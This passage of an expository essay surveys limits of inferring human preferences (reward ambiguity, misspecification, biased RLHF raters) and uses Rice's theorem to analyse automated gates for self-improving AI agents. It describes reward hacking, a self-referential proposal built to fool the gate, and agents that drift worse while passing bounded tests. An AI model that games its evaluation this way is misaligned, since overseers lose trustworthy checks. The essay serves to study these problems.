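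Learning the biases worked better than assuming a standard model, but Shah and colleagues were disappointed because the networks' imprecise planning reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. This was true for agents that made no random errors. For agents that did, the exact planner performed far worse than the learned one.

The last row illustrates the impossibility theorem. With no assumption about rationality, the network learned almost nothing about the rewards, yet it predicted behaviour better than the network trained on known rewards, getting 72% of the rational agent's moves right in new grids compared with 62%. Predicting accurately what people will do is therefore no evidence that a program has correctly inferred what they want.

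The method needs tasks in which we already know what people want. Such tasks exist, even though requiring them sounds like assuming the answer. For example, we can be fairly sure that a chess player in a tournament wants to win. The assumption that people have the same biases in other tasks is harder to defend, and Shah and colleagues admit that biases probably differ between tasks. The experiment also used no human data.

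### Asking people directly

Asking Tom what he wants would be simpler, but his answer is also behaviour, and a planner can get it wrong like any other behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. They also cite a study in which some people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument for one of them. Asking works if we assume that people's answers are mostly right. This is a normative assumption, but most people would accept it for everyday matters.

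Even honest and accurate answers can lack the information needed to infer what people want. A common method is to show people two short clips of a robot and ask which is better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that such comparisons sometimes can't determine the best policy. Suppose a robot is in a maze and the clips are all equally long. Adding 2 points to the reward for every step raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so the comparisons stay the same. But if the robot used to lose 1 point per step, it now gains 1 point, so it is rewarded for staying in the maze.

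### Which ambiguities are harmless

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) instead assume that the model of behaviour is right and work out which reward functions fit the data. They then ask whether the remaining ambiguity matters, which it does not if all these functions lead to the same decision.

One of their theorems covers a Boltzmann-rational person in a known environment. Let γ be the discount rate, a number below 1 by which the person multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. Two reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour if and only if we can turn one into the other by combining two kinds of change:

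- **Potential shaping:** choose any number Φ(*s*) for each situation *s*, and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′.
- **Redistribution:** change the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing their average.

Under potential shaping, whatever the person gains on entering a situation they lose on leaving it, so over an endless series of moves the total changes only by −Φ of the starting situation, whatever the person does. Redistribution changes the values of individual outcomes but keeps their average the same. For example, if half the tickets in a raffle win cake and half win coffee, someone who values a ticket at 5 may value cake at 10 and coffee at 0, or the other way round.

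Neither change affects which policies are best, so the ambiguity is harmless for a machine acting in the same environment, but it matters once the environment changes. If nine tickets in ten now win cake, a ticket is worth 9 on one account and 1 on the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, the data place no limit on the average reward of any action whose odds have changed.

They also found that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. Someone who always picks the better option shows only which one they prefer, but someone who makes Boltzmann errors also shows how strongly they prefer it, because they make fewer mistakes when one option is much better. This holds only if the errors have exactly the assumed form. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the mapping to people whose preferences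 can reverse as a reward gets closer, as Tom's seem to do overnight.

This work doesn't weaken Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it assumes a model of how people choose. But it clearly improves our understanding of the problem's structure by showing exactly what remains uncertain once we have such a model, and which uses of the reward are safe despite that uncertainty.

### How wrong the model may be

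No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how much error a method can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives an exact answer for a program that assumes Boltzmann rationality. The program is guaranteed to find a reward with the right best policies if and only if, in every situation, the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. A program that assumes perfect rationality has no such tolerance for error.

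This explains why Tom is a hard case and a clumsy chess player may not be. If Tom really wants to get up, what he does most often is the wrong action.

Both models also need the right discount rate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that a nearly correct rate does not guarantee a nearly correct result, however small the error. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would give one. For example, suppose a program assumes a rate of 0.95 when the true rate is 0.949. Potential shaping with 0.95 doesn't change the behaviour the program predicts, so the program may infer a reward that includes some. At the true rate the shaping terms no longer cancel, which leaves 0.001 × Φ(*s*′) for each visit to *s*′. If Φ(*s*′) is 10,000, that is 10 points a visit, which may far outweigh anything the person cares about.

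They call this a serious challenge to inferring preferences from behaviour, and it is one for anyone who needs a guarantee. But the theorem doesn't show that large errors are typical, because nothing in particular would lead a program to add such large numbers, and one that favours small rewards would avoid them. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the reward functions available to a program, but note that the restricted set must still include the true one.

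### Systems trained on human feedback

Developers train many language models on human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually model people's choices with Boltzmann rationality, where *d* is the difference between the two answers' scores.

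Much of the ambiguity is harmless here. Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a question changes neither the comparisons nor which answer is best. When the model gives a single answer, it also has no later steps to discount. These problems can return when a model works through a long task and the order of its actions matters. Raters may then see only part of what the model did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) works out what remains ambiguous in that case, but assumes that we know how raters form beliefs about what they don't see.

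Many of the known failures have a more ordinary cause. The reward model is a poor proxy for people's choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such models on features like length, jargon and vagueness, and found that they disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations. Further training can make this worse. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the score keeps rising while the true quality falls. More data and better reward models can reduce these errors, because we know what people chose.

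The missing assumption matters when people choose badly. If most raters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, their choices don't show whether they value flattery or were fooled by it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that a program can separate the features that matter from those that don't, if the settings it learns from differ only in the features that don't. But if raters fall for flattery in every setting, this method will treat flattery as a feature that matters.

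In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a version of the problem arises for a user who repeatedly chooses among options that sometimes fail. Suppose the user notices every success but mistakes a quarter of failures for successes. An option that works 60% of the time then seems to work 70% of the time, so the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option does work 70% of the time. Anyone who sees only the choices can only guess which user made them.

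In this example the ambiguity is mostly harmless, because the bias doesn't change which option seems best. It would be harmful if failures looked like successes to the user more often than real successes did, since the order of the options would reverse. Biechy and colleagues show that confirmation bias can also do harm, because a user who explains away failures of a favourite option may stick with a bad one forever.

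The proposed remedy is to make the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually gives up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. If the user was confident enough in the option to begin with, this distinguishes the two kinds of user after a number of failures that can be calculated in advance. It doesn't work for every bias. For example, it can't detect a tendency to overlook some successes while noticing every failure. A company would also need a good reason to make its product fail on purpose.

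### Language models as judges of human error

Language models are trained on a lot of text about people who oversleep and wish they hadn't. If asked about Tom, a model will probably give the fourth explanation. It seems to have learned the normative assumptions that people share, which would have been very hard to write down in 2017.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use this knowledge in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. A language model estimates how likely it is that each human choice reflects a bias, and training gives the choices that are more likely to be biased a lower β, so that they count for less. In one of their examples, Linda was concerned about social justice as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When three out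 of four choices in the training data were biased like this, models trained with their method preferred the unbiased answer significantly more often than models trained in the usual way.

The judge didn't supply the whole assumption. Its verdicts tended to be backwards for some biases, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the verdicts. This is the same problem as the reversed reward, and solving it again required outside information. But 20 examples per bias is far less than a full theory of human irrationality, so the difficulty has become much smaller, at least for questions that have a correct answer.

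Many questions about what people want have no agreed answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and other research in which people disagreed about which choices were rational. A language model that has to decide whether a choice was a mistake will give one of the disputed answers, and which one may depend on the text it was trained on and on who rated its outputs. If developers trained the model on human feedback, it may also share the biases it is supposed to detect.

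So a language model can supply the missing assumption where people broadly agree, but is likely to conceal it where they don't. People can at least inspect and dispute the labelled examples that Horter and colleagues used, but developers have no such list when a model only outputs a conclusion about what users really want.

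## Rice's theorem: program checkers and gates for self-improving AI

A developer who knows exactly what people want from a program still has to check that the program does it, and no checker can do this for every program. Turing proved a special case in the 1930s, that no procedure can always tell whether a program halts (eventually finishes) or runs forever. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, so the verdict would be wrong.

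In the early 1950s, Henry Rice extended Turing's halting result to nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour (what it outputs for each input, and whether it halts), as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property. For example, suppose a checker could recognise every program that squares its input. To find out whether a program *A* halts, we could write a new program that runs *A* and then squares its input. The new program squares its input if and only if *A* halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

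The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop. It also doesn't rule out a checker that covers fewer programs or gives weaker guarantees. Engineers have used checkers with both kinds of limits on ordinary software for decades, and researchers now propose them for AI systems that modify themselves.

### Checking ordinary programs

We can cover fewer programs by using a language in which every program halts. Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, points out that a program must halt if all its loops repeat a fixed number of times. Such a language can't express every computation that halts. We could list its programs, run the *n*th one on the input *n*, and add 1 to the result. This computation always halts, but it differs from every program on the list. The loss is often harmless, because it is easy to see that most real programs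 halt.

Another approach, called abstract interpretation, keeps track of the range of values each variable might have. Take a program with three steps:

1. Read a number *x* between 0 and 1.
2. Replace *x* with *x* − 0.2*x*.
3. Calculate 1/(*x* + 0.1).

The program would fail if *x* + 0.1 were ever 0. A simple analyser calculates that 0.2*x* lies between 0 and 0.2, and then that *x* − 0.2*x* lies between −0.2 and 1, because it does not account for both terms containing the same *x*. So *x* + 0.1 seems to lie between −0.1 and 1.1. The analyser raises an alarm because that range includes 0.

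The alarm is false because *x* − 0.2*x* is 0.8*x*, so *x* + 0.1 is at least 0.1. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) use the second step as an example in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* and avoid the problem by simplifying the algebra first. The ranges may be too wide but are never too narrow. Such an analyser can therefore raise false alarms but can't miss any error of the kind it covers, as Miné (2012) explains in *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs*.

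Loops need another technique because the range can keep growing without ever settling. Suppose *x* starts at 0 and a loop repeatedly replaces it with 0.5*x* + 1. The upper end of the range goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. Blanchet and colleagues make the analyser raise the upper end to the next number on a fixed list, such as 1, 10 and 100. If *x* is between 0 and 10, another pass through the loop gives at most 6, so *x* never exceeds 10. The true limit is 2, but 10 may be good enough to show that the number never gets too large for the computer to store.

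Blanchet and colleagues tested their analyser on 132,000 lines of control software. Their starting version raised 1,200 false alarms. They traced the alarms to their causes and refined the analyser until only 11 remained, or 3 for some versions of the software. The analysis took under two hours on an ordinary computer. The analyser became known as Astrée. Monniaux (2018) reports in *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* that it checked 380,000 lines of aircraft control code in ten and a half hours with no false alarms.

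### Writing code that a checker can handle

These results depend heavily on how people write such software. Blanchet and colleagues checked code that a tool had mostly generated from engineers' diagrams and that never requests extra memory while running. Monniaux notes that the guidelines for critical software generally forbid recursion, where a function calls itself. On less suitable code, an analyser might raise alarms on 5% of the operations it checks. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that ruling these out by hand would take several person-years for a program of a few hundred thousand lines.

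Rice's theorem covers all programs, including ones nobody would want to write. Many different programs do the same job, and an engineer needs only one that the checker can handle. If the checker flags correct code, the engineer can often rewrite it more simply without losing any needed function. This is the main reason the workaround succeeds, and it is why Steinhardt could cite program analysis as an argument against work on Löb's theorem.

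Termination provers, which try to show that a program halts, weaken the guarantee in a different way, by returning "unknown" when they fail. The usual method is to find a quantity that falls with every pass through a loop and can't fall forever. Suppose a loop runs while *x* and *y* are both positive whole numbers. Each pass either lowers *y* by 1, or lowers *x* by 1 and sets *y* to any whole number the user types. The number of passes can't be known in advance, but the ordinal ω·*x* + *y* always falls, so the loop must end, for the same reason that Goodstein's sequences do.

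In *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko describe a prover that handles more than 20,000 lines of code, which they tested on device drivers. A commentary in Communications of the ACM says that people naturally react to such work by thinking the researchers must have made a mistake, and explains that they don't claim to have solved the halting problem. There has also been some structural progress. The survey *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) covers restricted classes of programs for which a procedure can always decide termination.

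SV-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, penalises wrong answers much more than missing ones. A tool gets 2 points for correctly reporting that a program halts, none for "unknown", and −32 for reporting that a program halts when it doesn't. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave the competition's 2,328 termination tasks to several language models and counted a model's answer as "unknown" whenever its ten attempts disagreed. Two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have come second and third.

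However, a language model's verdict is not a proof. When these two models correctly answered that a program could run forever, only about 41% of their answers included a description of an endless run that a checking program accepted. Checking such a description is much easier than finding one, so a language model could safely search for one as long as a separate checker decides whether to accept it. Conventional tools can also do well without guessing. According to *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026), the tool CPV solved the second-largest number of termination tasks without giving a wrong answer.

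### A gate for self-improving agents

Some AI agents now propose changes to their own code or instructions, and an automated gate, such as a set of tests or a second model, accepts or rejects each change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else.

They treat agents as programs. In their simplest case, an agent's true score is 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The gate is a program that always halts. It receives the current agent *p* and a proposed replacement *q*, and should accept *q* exactly when *q* has the higher true score.

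Suppose *p* outputs 0, so its score is 0. The replacement *q* works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace *p* with *q*.
2. If the gate accepts, *q* outputs 0. If the gate rejects, *q* outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that use their own code, guarantees that such a *q* exists. If the gate accepts *q*, *q* scores 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects *q*, *q* scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. The same argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour, provided some program scores higher than another.

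Moser and colleagues prove that a gate also fails if it only has to search a list of proposals for one improvement, even if it can read the code that generates the list. The first proposal on their list is a program that runs the gate on this same list, outputs 0 if the gate chooses it, and otherwise outputs 1. All the other proposals are copies of *p*. If the gate chooses the first proposal, it has chosen a program that is no better than *p*. If it doesn't, the first proposal is an improvement, and the gate has either missed it or chosen a copy of *p*.

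Random choices don't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts, and is wrong with probability at most 1/3. By weak König's lemma, for each proposal there is a limit to how many coins it tosses. A program without randomness could therefore go through every series of tosses, calculate the probability that the gate accepts, and accept if this is at least 1/2. That program would be a deterministic gate that is never wrong, which the first theorem rules out.

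Keeping the gate secret makes it harder for an agent to construct the troublesome proposal, but the proposal still exists, and an agent that sees enough of the gate's decisions may learn to predict them. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, but that doesn't show that people make better gates.

Moser and colleagues say that their methods are classical and that their first theorem nearly restates Rice's. They think they add an explicit proposal that defeats the gate, the result about search, and conditions that restore the guarantees. The first two seem to add less than Moser and colleagues suggest. A standard proof of Rice's theorem also uses Kleene's theorem to build a program that does the opposite of what the checker decides. Searching is no easier than judging, because we could test any update by giving the searcher a list containing only that update. A perfect searcher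 would therefore be a perfect gate, so the second theorem follows from the first in a couple of lines.

### Bounded evaluation and drift

The guarantees hold again if the gate uses a bounded score, which counts only what an agent does within *T* steps, and if there are limits on the number of proposals and the time it takes to generate each one. The gate can then run them all and return the first whose bounded score is higher than the current agent's. It finds an improvement in the bounded score whenever there is one and never returns anything else. The self-referential proposal no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search within its own *T* steps, and the search takes longer than that.

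Moser and colleagues formalised this theorem and the two impossibility theorems in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) get around Rice's theorem in the same way, by judging a self-modifying program only on a simulation of limited length.

Moser and colleagues also prove that an agent can get worse with every update the gate accepts, even though this approach looks like the workaround that succeeded for ordinary software. The table shows their construction for six tasks, with one point for each task solved. The bounded score counts only tasks solved within the time limit.

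| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the agent faster at one task and unable to do another. With 2*k* tasks, the bounded score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. The Lean formalisation doesn't include this result, but anyone can check it by counting. The result doesn't require self-reference or an agent trying to fool the gate.

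The original gate failed because it couldn't predict everything a program might do. The paper proves that the difficulty now lies in what the gate can't observe, since the bounded score leaves this out and the agent can get worse in exactly those respects.

The proof shows only that drift can happen, not that it usually does. The example is also rather artificial, because people would probably notice if an agent that solves every task scored 0 on their test. If nobody can wait longer than the time limit, late answers are worthless and the bounded score is the right one. But the same numbers would arise in a more realistic case, where each update teaches the agent one task on the test and makes it forget two that the test leaves out.

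Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. This would expose the drift in the table, but for any fixed limit one can build the same example with slower programs. It is an open question how fast an agent can drift if it adapts to the evaluation schedule.

### What a bounded score would need

An analyser like Astrée makes errors in only one direction, so people can rely on it when it raises no alarm. A bounded score also errs in only one direction. It is never higher than the true score, because an agent that solves a task within the time limit does solve it. But the gate can still make mistakes when it compares two agents, because it may underestimate the old agent by more than it underestimates the new one.

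To prevent drift, the gate would need a lower limit on the new agent's true score and an upper limit on the old agent's. If it accepts an update only when the new agent's lower limit is above the old agent's upper limit, every accepted update raises the true score. For the upper limit, the gate could count every task on which the old agent ran out of time as solved. In the table, the original agent's upper limit would then be 6 and its replacement's lower limit only 1, so the gate would reject the first update. For scores that a program can only approximate, Moser and colleagues similarly suggest accepting an update only when the approximation guarantees a known margin.

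Such a gate would reject many real improvements. A prover that could sometimes show that the old agent would never finish a task would prevent some of these rejections, but not all of them. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after finding a proof that the change is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A machine can list all the updates that have a proof, but no machine can list all the real improvements, because it would have to recognise every old agent that runs forever.

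A gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe may still accept more safe changes than one that estimates which changes are safe. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares the two over a million proposed changes. The estimating gate judges by features that safe and unsafe changes share, so it has to be very strict to keep its errors rare. If its chances of accepting an unsafe change must add up to no more than 1, it would accept only about 87 out of a million safe changes in Scrivens's example. The gate that requires proof has no such limit, and Scrivens credits it with accepting about 500,000.

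The second figure assumes that the gate can prove half of the safe changes safe, which may be optimistic. Scrivens's method starts from a system known to be safe and accepts any change too small to use up its safety margin. In a test with 147,456 adjustable numbers on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the method accepted 35% of safe changes. But it relied on an estimate of how strongly a change affects the system's behaviour. With a proved limit instead, it worked only for up to 17,408 adjustable numbers.

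The choice of property also matters. "This program never divides by zero" is an exact statement about one program, so engineers can check each new version without comparing it with the last, and errors don't build up from version to version. A gate could check a safety requirement the same way if someone could state it exactly, but "this agent does what people want" is much harder to define that way.

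Finally, the agent would have to propose changes that the gate can analyse. Programmers willingly write code that checkers can analyse because they want their software to work. An agent rewarded for getting its changes accepted, however, has a reason to look for the gate's mistakes. Even if the agent isn't looking for them, picking the highest-scoring of many proposals favours those that the gate overrates.

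Developers could restrict the agent to changes that the gate can analyse, or require a proof with each change, as Amin suggests. Moser and colleagues list restricted changes among possible remedies, though it is still unknown which restrictions would restore which guarantees. Aircraft software loses little by avoiding recursion, but nobody has shown that an AI system could keep improving under a comparable restriction, particularly if most of its improvement comes from adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network.
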